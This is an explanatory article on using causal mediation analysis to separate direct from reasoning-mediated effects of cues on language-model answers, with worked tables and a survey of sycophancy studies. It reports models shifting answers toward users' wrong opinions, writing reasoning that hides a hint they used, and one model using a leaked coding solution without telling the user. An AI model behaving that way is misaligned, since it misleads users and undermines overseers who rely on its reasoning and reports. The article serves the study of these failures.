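# Separating direct from mediated effects to diagnose sycophancy and shortcut answering in language models

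## What problem is the split into direct and mediated effects meant to solve?

Causal mediation analysis is a set of statistical methods for dividing the effect of one variable on another into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate step and the part that does not. Medical researchers can use it to estimate how much of a drug's benefit comes from lower blood pressure. Researchers who study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it because a model's answer often changes even when the question stays the same. For example, the answer may shift toward an opinion the user mentions. Mediation analysis is a way to find the intermediate steps through which the opinion affected the answer.

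### One question, asked twice

A multiple-choice question might ask which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere, with the options (A) nitrogen, (B) oxygen, (C) argon and (D) carbon dioxide. A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software then draws one. When the letter is due, the model might put 90% on A, which is correct, and 5% on B. If the question is asked again with the sentence "I think the answer is B" added, the model might put 60% on A and 35% on B.

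The added sentence is a cue, or a part of the prompt that points to an answer. Many papers call it a hint. The answer it points to, here B, is the cued answer. Experimenters usually choose a wrong one, so that following the cue shows up as an error. A model shows sycophantic agreement if it would have answered A but switches to B because the user said B. Cues can also come from sources other than a user's opinion. For example, a prompt might open with several solved examples in which the right option is always A. A model that picks A for the next question because of that pattern is shortcut answering, which means it bases its answer on a surface feature of the input instead of the content that determines the right answer.

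The total effect of the cue is the change in the probability of the cued answer when the experimenter adds the cue and lets everything after it change in response. In the example, it is 30 percentage points. Many current models write out reasoning, also called chain of thought, before they answer, and the cue can change this reasoning too. The reasoning can run from a line to many pages, and it differs between runs even when the prompt stays the same. For these models, the probability of B is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written, so experimenters estimate it by asking many times with the cue and many times without. Asking once each way is unreliable because a model that is likely to give either A or B will sometimes switch on a second try even without the cue.

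Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) point out in *SWAY* that the usual definition of sycophancy is already causal. Calling an answer sycophantic means claiming that the same model, given the same content, would have answered differently if the user had taken a different view, and a single conversation can't show whether that is true.

### What the total effect leaves open

A 30-point shift toward oxygen could come from copying, where the "B" in the user's sentence raises the probability that the model answers B regardless of its reasoning. The cue could also change the reasoning, so that the model writes about how much oxygen living things need, concludes that oxygen must be the most abundant gas, and answers B. Or the model could be using the user's answer as evidence. People who volunteer an answer are right more often than chance, so a reader who knew nothing about the atmosphere would do well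 to lean toward B.

A small graph with three points, the cue, the reasoning and the answer, helps to separate these. One arrow runs from the cue to the reasoning and another from the reasoning to the answer. A third runs directly from the cue to the answer, because the model can draw on all the earlier text, including the user's sentence, when it computes the final letter. The reasoning is the mediator, the intermediate variable through which part of the effect may pass. Splitting the total effect means estimating how many of the 30 points pass through the reasoning and how many come directly from the cue, though defining the two parts exactly takes more care than this description suggests.

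When a model copies the user's suggested answer, the suggestion affects the answer directly. When the suggestion biases the model's written reasoning, the effect on the answer is mediated by that reasoning. A model can also treat the user's view as evidence, and this can happen by either route. It might write that the user leans toward B and may have grounds for it, or it might raise the probability of B without writing this. The split therefore separates effects by route but doesn't determine whether a given route amounts to deference.

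Developers and outside auditors read a model's written reasoning to check what it is doing, so it matters in practice whether a cue changes the answer through that reasoning or directly. If the cue works by distorting the reasoning, there is at least a bad argument for a careful reader to find. If it affects the answer directly, the reasoning may be the same text the model would have written without the cue, and reading it carefully won't reveal the cause. The remedies also differ, since training a model to argue better does little about an influence that bypasses the argument.

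### Where the worry came from

Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) posed the problem in its current form in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added cues to multiple-choice prompts, such as solved examples in which the correct option was always A. The models' answers shifted toward the option the cue suggested, but the written reasoning justified them on other grounds and omitted the cue.

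*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar cue on five assistants then in use, with open-ended factual questions. The user said, in a deliberately weak cue, "I think the answer is [incorrect answer], but I'm really not sure." This lowered accuracy by up to 27%. Meta's LLaMA 2 had the largest drop, and GPT-4 was affected least. In a separate test, the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The paper cautions that how far a model ought to update on a user's belief is "a nuanced question".

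They also proposed that sycophancy comes partly from the human judgments used to train assistants, in which people choose the better of two responses. In 15,000 such pairs, a match with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. That explanation now looks weaker. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded three preference datasets and recorded whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Preferred responses were more agreeable than the rejected ones by 10.6 points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The margin was often largest where the user was right, and if much of the agreement is warranted, agreement alone is a poor measure of sycophancy.

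Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, but Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that this reasoning often omitted a cue that had changed the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), a review of this line of work, describes models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" when they had demonstrably used the hint. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a related omission in programming work. Testers left the solution to a coding task somewhere in the model's working files, and Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. The sample was small, and the test covered the final message to the user, not the reasoning.

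A cue that the reasoning never mentions can still affect the answer through that reasoning, so its effect is not necessarily direct. In the oxygen example, the bent paragraph never mentions the user, yet the whole effect passes through it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a related point in its subtitle, which says that reasoning "can be faithful without hint verbalization". Counting mentions measures only what the reasoning discloses, so finding the route requires an experiment that changes the cue and the reasoning separately.

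### How far cues move the models of 2026

Cue effects persist, but they now vary so much between models and wordings that a single typical figure would mislead. The cleanest recent comparison is Huang and Zhang's *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model judged whether the action in a short moral story was wrong, then answered again after the user stated the opposite verdict with fair confidence. A matched control removed only the user's line, so the comparison excludes switching that would happen anyway when a model is asked twice. The user's opinion raised the rate of switching by 38.1 percentage points in GPT-5-mini, 25.5 in Claude Sonnet 5 and 13.1 in Claude Haiku 4.5, but did not change it in Claude Opus 5. The stories have no answer key, so these figures measure movement toward the user's view, not lost accuracy.

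Averages of this kind also combine stories on which the opinion had very different effects. Huang and Zhang asked each model about each story 21 times beforehand. On stories where at least four of those answers differed from the majority, the effect of the opinion was about 40 points larger than on stories where all 21 agreed. On the ten stories where its answers were least consistent, Sonnet 5 switched 91.7 points more often than its control. This pattern is consistent with opinions changing answers when the model is nearly undecided, but also with the informational account, since an unsure reader has more reason to consider an opinion. Unanimous stories were so common, however, that they still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions affected most.

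The wording of a user's preference also affects how much models agree with it. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) put 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, to 106 models. "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by an average of 24 points over the neutral question, with increases in 105 of the models. "Luna is the better choice, right?" lowered it by an average of 7.1 points, and newer models were generally more resistant. GPT-5.6-Luna's agreement rose 48 points with the first wording and fell 28 with the second. Both wordings reveal much the same preference, so a model weighing the preference itself should have treated them alike.

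Other studies point the same way with less comparable measures:

- Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile matched to the user, placed just before the query, raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.
- *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) paired wrong suggestions on probability exercises with different justifications. The most damaging were wrong solutions that another model had actually produced. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, strong on the plain exercises, were highly vulnerable to them, and Gemini 3 Flash was the most robust. A cue of this kind carries an argument as well as an opinion.
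- *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), on questions that combine text with other media, reports single-turn rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 that run from 0.9% to 76.4% depending on the test.
- In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), every model tested on decision advice gave more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant trend since 2024.

Some of the spread comes from differences in definition. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts a question as sycophantic if at least one of several wrong opinions flips the answer, which will give a higher rate than averaging over the opinions. Bhalla and Gligorić compare how often a model chooses an answer when pushed toward it and when pushed away from it. Their score is the logarithm of the ratio of these two rates, so a score of 1 means a tenfold difference. Their highest score, 5.97 for Mistral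 Large 3, is almost exactly the maximum allowed by the tiny constant they add to avoid dividing by zero, so it means only that the model almost never chose the answer when pushed away from it.

Laboratories' reports are hard to compare with these results. Anthropic scores sycophancy in an audit of about 4,100 simulated sessions, where one model probes the system under test and another grades the transcripts for "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition". Mythos 5.1 scored as less sycophantic than its predecessors, but the audit has no matched prompts with and without a cue, so it yields no total effect. Anthropic also describes sycophancy in Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. Huang and Zhang's data support this when the user mildly disputes the answer without offering another, as the effect falls from 15.2 points in Sonnet 4.6 to 4.0 in Sonnet 5. But when the user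 states the opposite opinion, the effect rises from 2.9 points to 25.5.

In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether written reasoning protects models against this influence. They used 12,165 yes/no questions drawn from Chinese search queries, with reasoning switched off and on. The cue was "I think the answer is Yes" (or No), followed by "What do you think?", and the models could also reply "Uncertain". The table shows the results for cases where the user's opinion was wrong. Because these are yes/no questions, the wrong answer in those cases is the cued answer, so the rise in wrong answers, shown in the last column, is the total effect.

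| Model | Reasoning | Correct, without → with cue | Wrong, without → with cue | Total effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | off | 53.3% → 51.7% | 20.6% → 26.8% | +6.2 |
| Qwen | on | 61.3% → 56.1% | 29.3% → 41.4% | +12.1 |
| DeepSeek | off | 51.5% → 47.4% | 21.0% → 22.1% | +1.1 |
| DeepSeek | on | 56.7% → 54.8% | 19.9% → 26.9% | +7.0 |
| Doubao | off | 44.3% → 42.1% | 12.5% → 21.6% | +9.1 |
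| Doubao | on | 62.8% → 63.0% | 21.1% → 31.1% | +10.0 |

Reasoning was associated with more robustness in DeepSeek and Doubao, but less in Qwen, when robustness was measured by correct answers. Liu and colleagues found the same division when they measured sycophantic agreement, the share of initially correct answers that turned wrong. But reasoning was associated with a larger shift toward the user in all three models when measured by the total effect. Both results can hold because, with reasoning, fewer correct answers became uncertain, while more of the initially uncertain answers shifted to the user's side (56.1% of them in Qwen).

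The evidence for a division between the models is also weaker than it looks. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test ten times on 100 questions, rates of sycophantic agreement were between 4.9% and 6.6% for every model in both settings. These differences were well within the variation between runs. Some of the changes in the models' answers also had little to do with following the user's opinion. In DeepSeek without reasoning, the share of wrong answers rose by 1.6 points when the user stated the *right* answer, slightly more than when the user stated the wrong one. With reasoning off, a wrong opinion improved accuracy in all three models on questions whose true answer was "No", which suggests that adding any opinion made them more likely to answer "No".

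Switching reasoning on and off does not separate the two effects either. The cue's effect on Qwen is 6.2 points without reasoning and 12.1 points with it, but the difference cannot be taken as the part that passes through the reasoning. Without reasoning, Qwen also answers the plain questions differently, replying "Uncertain" to 26.2% of them, compared with 9.5% when it reasons. The 6.2 points therefore describe the direct effect in a model working under other conditions. To measure the direct effect in the reasoning model, an experimenter has to leave the reasoning in place and stop it from responding to the cue.

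## How are direct and indirect effects defined, and why do they not simply add up?

To stop a model's reasoning from responding to a cue such as the user's opinion, an experimenter has to combine a prompt that contains the opinion with reasoning that the model wrote without seeing it. This combination never arises by itself. The formal definitions of direct and indirect effects compare such combinations with ordinary runs. These definitions come largely from medical statistics. Robins and Greenland (1992) showed in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* that adjusting for the intermediate variable, the most common way of estimating a direct effect, can give a biased result. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave definitions that still work when effects do not simply add up. Studies of language models need such definitions because the effects of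 a cue and of altered reasoning are not guaranteed to add up.

### Four combinations of prompt and reasoning

Let *a* = 1 for the version of the prompt that contains the cue and *a* = 0 for the version that does not. M(a) is the reasoning the model writes after version *a*. Y(a, m) is the probability of the cued answer when the model is given version *a* followed by reasoning *m*. Y(a, M(a′)) is then the probability of the cued answer when the model is given version *a* followed by the reasoning it wrote after version *a′*.

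If *a* and *a′* are the same, the outcome is that of an ordinary run. If they differ, it is a nested counterfactual, which is the outcome under one version of the prompt with the mediator as it would be under the other. In a language model, an experimenter can produce these mixed cases by transplant, placing the reasoning generated under one version of the prompt after the other version and reading the answer. Each quantity is again an average over many texts. Whether the average over transplants equals the average nested counterfactual depends on further assumptions, including one called cross-world independence.

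The table gives invented probabilities of the cued answer for a question like the one about the atmosphere. The user's opinion (B, oxygen) has an unusually strong effect on the answer to this question.

| | Reasoning written without the cue | Reasoning written with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt without the cue** | Y(0, M(0)) = 0.10 | Y(0, M(1)) = 0.40 |
| **Prompt with the cue** | Y(1, M(0)) = 0.30 | Y(1, M(1)) = 0.90 |

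Every effect in the split except the controlled direct effect is a difference between two of these cells. The total effect compares the two ordinary runs. For a direct effect, as *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* explains, the mediator (here, the reasoning) has the same value on both sides of the comparison, so only the prompt changes. For an indirect effect, the prompt stays the same and only the reasoning changes. The direct effect therefore has two versions, one for each kind of reasoning that can be held fixed, and the indirect effect has two, one for each prompt.

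| Effect | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 |
| Natural direct effect | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Total direct effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
| Natural indirect effect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |

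The natural effects start from the run without the user's sentence. Adding the sentence while keeping the original reasoning raises the probability of B by 20 points (the natural direct effect). Leaving the sentence out but supplying the reasoning it provoked raises it by 30 (the natural indirect effect). The total direct and total indirect effects start from the run with the sentence. Deleting the sentence but keeping the reasoning it provoked lowers the probability by 50 points (the total direct effect), and keeping the sentence but restoring the original reasoning lowers it by 60 (the total indirect effect).

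The names vary between fields. Robins and Greenland called the natural versions "pure", and *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) treats "pure direct effect" and "natural direct effect" as synonyms. But some writers use "natural indirect effect" for what the table calls the total indirect effect. In the example, that would change the figure from 0.30 to 0.60, so readers need the formula as well as the name.

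### Fixing the reasoning to one text

The controlled direct effect is Y(1, m) − Y(0, m), where the experimenter chooses *m*. They might place the same neutral paragraph about the atmosphere after both versions of the prompt, or replace the reasoning with three dots. Each choice of *m* gives its own controlled direct effect. When nothing else influences both the reasoning and the answer, the natural direct effect is a weighted average of these effects, with each *m* weighted by the probability that the model writes it without the cue.

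Pearl illustrates the difference between natural and controlled direct effects with a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because the patient takes no aspirin when untreated, and the drug does nothing without it. The controlled direct effect at a normal dose of aspirin is not zero. Similarly, a model might follow the user's opinion only when its reasoning ends undecided, and might write undecided reasoning only when the user has stated an opinion. The opinion's natural direct effect on the answer would be zero, but an experimenter who inserted undecided reasoning by hand would find a large controlled direct effect.

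Liu and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning, which comes close to measuring a controlled direct effect with *m* set to an empty text. Pearl notes that the indirect effect has no controlled version, because no setting of the mediator can switch off the direct path. Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect leaves a mixture of mediation and interaction.

### Interaction

In the example, the natural direct effect (0.20) and the natural indirect effect (0.30) account for only 0.50 of the total effect of 0.80. The other 0.30 is the interaction, the part that appears only when the cue and the reasoning it altered are both present. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes it in terms of the four cells:

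Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0, M(0)) = 0.90 − 0.40 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.30

The user's sentence adds 20 points after ordinary reasoning but 50 points after reasoning that leans toward oxygen, and the interaction is the 30-point difference. This could happen if the model doubts a weak argument for B without the user's agreement but accepts it with that agreement.

The interaction can also be the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* cites an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero although the treatment works. A language model could behave the same way if the cue led it to write "the user seems well informed, so I will go with their answer" without naming the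 answer. In a prompt with no user opinion, that sentence would not favor any answer. If the prompt included the user's opinion but the model's reasoning were ordinary, the model might ignore the user. It would then answer B only when the opinion and the sentence were both present, so both natural effects would be zero even though the model wrote that it would defer to the user.

Interaction can also be negative. If either the user's sentence or the altered reasoning is enough on its own to raise B from 0.10 to 0.90, the natural direct, natural indirect and total effects are all 0.80, so the interaction is −0.80.

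The total effect can be split without a remainder in two ways, each of which assigns the interaction to one of the paths. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) gives both. In the example, the natural direct effect plus the total indirect effect is 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80, and the total direct effect plus the natural indirect effect is 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80. The two splits agree only if there is no interaction on the additive scale. Pearl reached the same result by considering the change in reverse. The total effect equals the natural indirect effect of adding the cue minus the natural direct effect of removing it. Removing the cue in the example changes the probability by −0.50, and 0.30 − (−0.50) = 0.80. In a linear model, removing the cue undoes the effect of adding it, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

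Work on language models has not always accounted for the remainder. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes the total effect as the sum of direct and indirect effects, but says it measures the natural indirect effect. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* defines both effects from the uncued run, as the natural versions above do. These definitions are sound, but the two effects need not sum to the total, and a reader who adds them will overlook any interaction.

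### Why percentage shares mislead

Researchers often summarize a mediation analysis by the share of the total effect that is direct. In the example, this share is 0.20/0.80 = 25% with the natural direct effect and 0.50/0.80 = 62.5% with the total direct effect. One researcher could therefore report that the cue works mostly through the reasoning, while another could use the same four numbers to report that the cue mostly bypasses the reasoning.

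Which version is more useful depends on the intended change. Pearl gives the example of a drug manufacturer that wants to remove a side effect and needs to know how well the drug would work without it. Similarly, if a developer could make the model's reasoning immune to user opinions, only the natural direct effect would remain, and the total effect would fall from 80 points to 20. Blocking the direct path instead would leave only the natural indirect effect of 30 points. These changes would remove 60 and 50 points, which add up to more than 80 because each change alone eliminates the interaction.

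Shares are even harder to interpret when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Pearl discusses a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which promotes clots, so its indirect effect is protective. A user's wrong opinion could work similarly as a cue if it prompted the model to check the claim and argue against it. Suppose the probability of the cued answer is 0.10 without the cue, 0.50 with the cue and the original reasoning, 0.05 with only the altered reasoning, and 0.45 with both. The natural direct effect is 0.40, the natural indirect effect is −0.05 and the total is 0.35, with no interaction. The direct share is 114% and the mediated share is −14%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* reports negative indirect effects for the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B when the cue was in the prompt's metadata.

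Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, report mediated shares well above 100%. They studied problem difficulty instead of cues. On programming problems, they measured how directly a model's internal state moved from its starting point to its end point while it reasoned, after correcting for the length of the text. They then estimated how much of the link between difficulty and this directness was statistically accounted for by how often the model changed strategy. The share was 145% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 135% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Gjølbye and colleagues explain that the direct part was small and had the opposite sign, so a mediated share of 145% leaves a direct share of −45%. They present these figures as descriptive, not causal, because the strategy changes and the internal movements come from the same generated texts.

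Noise can also make shares extreme, because dividing by a small or uncertain total magnifies any error. Gjølbye and colleagues also tested whether R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's internal encoding of difficulty, before it began to write, mediated the same link. The implied shares were −38% in programming and −137% in mathematics. They conclude that the encoding is not a mediator, but the size of the mathematics figure means very little because the ratio behind it has a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 371.

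Averaging shares over questions adds another distortion. If the direct effect is 20 of 80 points on one question and 3 of 4 points on another, the average of the two shares is 50%, although only 27% of the combined movement is direct. Reporting the four cells in percentage points avoids these problems and lets readers calculate either figure.

### Probabilities or log-odds

The split between direct and indirect effects also depends on whether they are measured in probabilities or log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%. A ten-point rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds, while one from 89% to 99% adds 2.5. A language model's last step converts a score for each possible next piece of text into a probability, and adding a fixed amount to just one of those scores raises the log-odds of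 that piece by the same amount, whatever its starting probability.

On this scale, the total effect in the main example is 4.39, the natural direct effect is 1.35 and the total direct effect is 2.60. The direct share is therefore 31% using the natural direct effect or 59% using the total direct effect, compared with 25% and 62.5% in probabilities. The two scales can also disagree about whether there is an interaction. Suppose the probability of B is 0.10 in the uncued run, 0.25 with only the cue, 0.50 with only the altered reasoning and 0.75 with both. The interaction is ten percentage points in probabilities but zero in log-odds, because the cue triples the odds of B with either reasoning. The direct share in log-odds is then one third for both direct effects.

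Pearl mentions that effects could also be defined as ratios instead of differences. In the main example, the cue alone multiplies the probability of B by 3 and the altered reasoning alone multiplies it by 4, but together they multiply it by 9 instead of 12. The interaction is therefore positive when measured by differences but negative when measured by ratios, so saying that cue and reasoning "reinforce each other" is meaningless unless the scale is specified.

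Probabilities are better for estimating how many answers a cue changes, and log-odds are better for comparing how strongly it influences the model on questions where the model starts out more or less certain. But when the reasoning varies, a few texts that leave the model almost certain can dominate the average log-odds. For example, if the model gives B a probability of 0.01% after one text and 50% after another, the average probability is 25%, but the average log-odds corresponds to a probability of about 1%.

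### Direct with respect to which mediator?

A direct effect is any effect that does not pass through the mediator the experimenter chose. If the mediator is the written reasoning, the direct effect of the user's sentence still passes through many layers of computation inside the model before it reaches the answer. Copying the answer letter the user suggested and weighing the user's opinion as evidence would both count as direct if they happened in those layers.

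The mediator can also be an internal activation, a set of numbers that the model computes on the way to its answer. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* studies such mediators with activation patching, copying an activation from one run into another and measuring how the output changes. An effect that is direct when the mediator is the written reasoning can be indirect when the mediator is an activation. If the mediator is the complete final-layer activation at the position where the model produces the answer letter, the direct effect is zero in every model, because the answer probabilities depend only on that activation. Nearly all of the effect will be direct if the mediator is instead the number of commas in the reasoning.

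Shares for different mediators also can't be added together. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Gjølbye and colleagues attribute 82% of the link between difficulty and directness to changes of strategy and 98% to expressions of uncertainty. Both analyses use the same model and problems, but the direct share is 18% in the first and 2% in the second.

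## Which assumptions does the split need, and do language models meet them?

Every split of a total effect that leaves no remainder uses a mixed outcome such as Y(1, M(0)), the outcome with the cue when the mediator keeps the value it has without the cue. In medicine, nobody can observe such an outcome for an individual. In Pearl's aspirin example, Y(1, M(0)) is a patient's recovery on the drug when they take the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug. Measuring it requires knowing both how much aspirin the patient takes when untreated and how well they recover on the drug with that amount. Pearl, following Robins and Greenland, notes that an experimenter would have to test the same patients both with and without the drug. This is rarely feasible, and the first test may change how a patient responds to the second.

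A trial that randomizes only the treatment still needs further assumptions to identify the indirect effect. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) shows that when the mediator and outcome each take two values, even the sign of the average indirect effect can never be determined from such a trial without them.

### The mediation formula, line by line

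With further assumptions, researchers can use the mediation formula to calculate the average of Y(1, M(0)) over a population, even though they never observe this outcome for anyone. To keep the proof simple, suppose each patient either takes aspirin (*m* = 1) or does not (*m* = 0). Y(*a*, *m*) is now 1 if the patient would recover and 0 if not, where *a* = 1 means the patient gets the drug. E stands for an average over patients, P for a share of patients, and Σ for a sum over the two values of *m*.

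1. E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m] × P(M(0) = m)
2. = Σ E[Y(1, m)] × P(M(0) = m)
3. = Σ E[Y | a = 1, M = m] × P(M = m | a = 0)

Line 1 sorts the patients by whether they would take aspirin if untreated, averages the outcomes within each group, and weights each average by the size of the group. This step requires no assumptions about the drug.

Line 2 drops the condition "M(0) = m", which requires cross-world independence. This means that a patient's outcome on the drug, at a fixed level of aspirin, is statistically independent of the aspirin they would take without the drug. If this holds, patients who would take aspirin without the drug would recover on the drug plus aspirin at the same rate as everyone else, so the average over all patients can replace the average over that group.

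Line 3 replaces the hypothetical quantities with ones that appear in the data. If researchers assigned the drug at random, the share of the untreated group that took aspirin estimates P(M(0) = 1). The recovery rate among treated patients who took aspirin estimates E[Y(1, 1)], provided that nothing else, such as severity of illness, influences both aspirin use and recovery in the treated group. If researchers have measured severity, they can apply the formula to patients of equal severity and then average the results. They could also assign both the drug and the aspirin at random, but they would have to assume that assigned aspirin works like aspirin the patient chose to take.

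Suppose 20% of untreated patients take aspirin. Among patients on the drug, 70% of those who take aspirin recover, and 20% of those who don't. The formula gives 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30. If 10% of untreated patients recover, the drug's natural direct effect is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.

### The dispute over line 2

In the causal models Pearl uses, each variable is a function of its direct causes and an error term, which stands for everything else that affects it. The mediator is f(a, e₁) and the outcome is g(a, m, e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are independent. M(0) is then f(0, e₁), and Y(1, m) is g(1, m, e₂). Because M(0) and Y(1, m) depend on separate error terms, they are independent, and line 2 follows. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, say that this "may sound reassuring" but shows how restrictive such models are, because they contain independence assumptions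 that no randomized experiment can verify. James Robins developed a weaker model that assumes independence only between quantities under the same treatment, such as Y(1, m) and M(1). It assumes nothing about the relation between Y(1, m) and M(0), so the natural direct effect can't be calculated from it.

Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, construct a case in which Pearl's model correctly predicts the result of every possible experiment on the treatment, mediator and outcome but gives the wrong natural direct effect. No experiment on those variables could reveal the error. People who think a scientific claim must be testable would reject the model for this reason. Robins and Richardson do not go that far. They point out that many experiments that are possible in principle are infeasible or unethical in practice,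 which blurs the line between testable and untestable claims. They also show that the natural direct effect becomes testable if the treatment has two components that an experimenter can vary separately, an approach now known as separable effects.

*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) gives a medical example of this failure, a hypothetical study of knee replacement with walking speed as the mediator and quality of life as the outcome. A hypothetical gene damages the knee joint and slows people down, but surgery removes this effect by replacing the joint with an artificial one. The gene also impairs healing, so after surgery it causes worse scars and lowers quality of life. Among people who have surgery, the gene has no effect on walking speed, and among people who do not, it affects quality of life only through walking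 speed, so neither group shows any confounding. But slow walkers without surgery are more likely to have the gene, so they would also be worse off after surgery. M(0) and Y(1, m) are therefore related, so line 2 is false.

Andrews and Didelez simulated this case with a yes/no measure of quality of life and plausible settings. The mediation formula was wrong by at most about 0.04, but the effects were small too. In one of the worst cases, the true natural direct effect was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017.

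### Bounds without the assumption

Researchers who reject line 2 can still calculate a range. For each value of *m*, they can bound the share of patients who would both take *m* untreated and recover on the drug with *m*. This share is at most the smaller of P(M(0) = m) and P(Y(1, m) = 1), and at least the larger of zero and the sum of those two probabilities minus 1. Adding the limits for both values of *m* gives the bounds that Robins and Richardson derived.

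In the aspirin example, the limits are 0 and 0.20 both for patients who would take aspirin if untreated and for those who would not. The average of Y(1, M(0)) is therefore between 0 and 0.40, and the natural direct effect is between −0.10 and 0.30. The formula's 0.20 is inside this range, but without cross-world independence we cannot tell from the data whether the drug's direct effect helps or harms. The bounds in the knee example were wider, from −0.424 to 0.566.

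Robins and Richardson called their bounds sharp, meaning that the true value could lie at either end. Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, derived the same bounds by another method and found them valid but not necessarily sharp. The limits for each *m* are as tight as possible, but adding them does not always give the tightest limits on the total.

### Why each question needs its own calculation

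Averages can mislead even when an experimenter controls both the treatment and the mediator. Imai and colleagues show this with a population split equally between two types of people. The table adapts their example to two types of question. The treatment is a cue, and the mediator is 1 if the model's reasoning goes through the options one by one and 0 otherwise. The outcome is 1 if the model gives the cued answer.

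| | Type 1 question | Type 2 question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator without the cue, M(0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mediator with the cue, M(1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Y(0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Y(0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Y(1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Y(1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

On average, the cue does not change the mediator and the mediator does not change the answer, yet the total indirect effect averages 1 rather than the 0 these averages suggest. On a type 1 question, the model with the cue goes through the options and gives the cued answer, because Y(1, 1) = 1. If an experimenter restored the reasoning it writes without the cue, the model would not give the cued answer, because Y(1, 0) = 0. The total indirect effect is therefore 1. On a type 2 question, it is Y(1, 0) − Y(1, 1), which is also 1. The natural direct effect is −1 on both types, so the total effect is 0.

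This example is contrived because the effect of going through the options reverses when the cue appears, but a more natural one leads to a similar error. Suppose the answer depends only on whether the reasoning includes a calculation. On half the questions, calculating keeps the model from giving the cued answer, and the cue makes the model skip the calculation. On the other half, calculating misleads the model into giving the cued answer, and the cue makes the model do the calculation. The cue's whole effect passes through the reasoning on every question. But the model calculates on half the questions with or without the cue, and averaged over all the questions, calculating doesn't change how often it gives the cued answer. The mediation formula applied to these averages gives 0.5 for Y(1, M(0)) instead of the true value, 0, so half of the effect looks direct.

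Steen and Vansteelandt explain that the size of an indirect effect depends partly on whether the individuals whose mediator responds most to the treatment are also the ones whose outcome responds most to the mediator. Separate averages of the two responses do not show whether this is so. For language models, experimenters can solve this problem by calculating the effects for each question before averaging them. Experimenters who transplant whole texts already do this, because reasoning about the atmosphere would make no sense after a question about history. The risk of error is greater when the mediator is a number, such as reasoning length or an activation value, because experimenters can easily average it over many questions.

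### Activations in a single forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the computation that turns a text into probabilities for the next piece of text. The same model and prompt always produce the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. If the mediator is an activation, the experimenter can use activation patching to copy its value from a run without the cue into a run with the cue. The probability of the cued answer in the patched run is exactly Y(1, M(0)) for that question.

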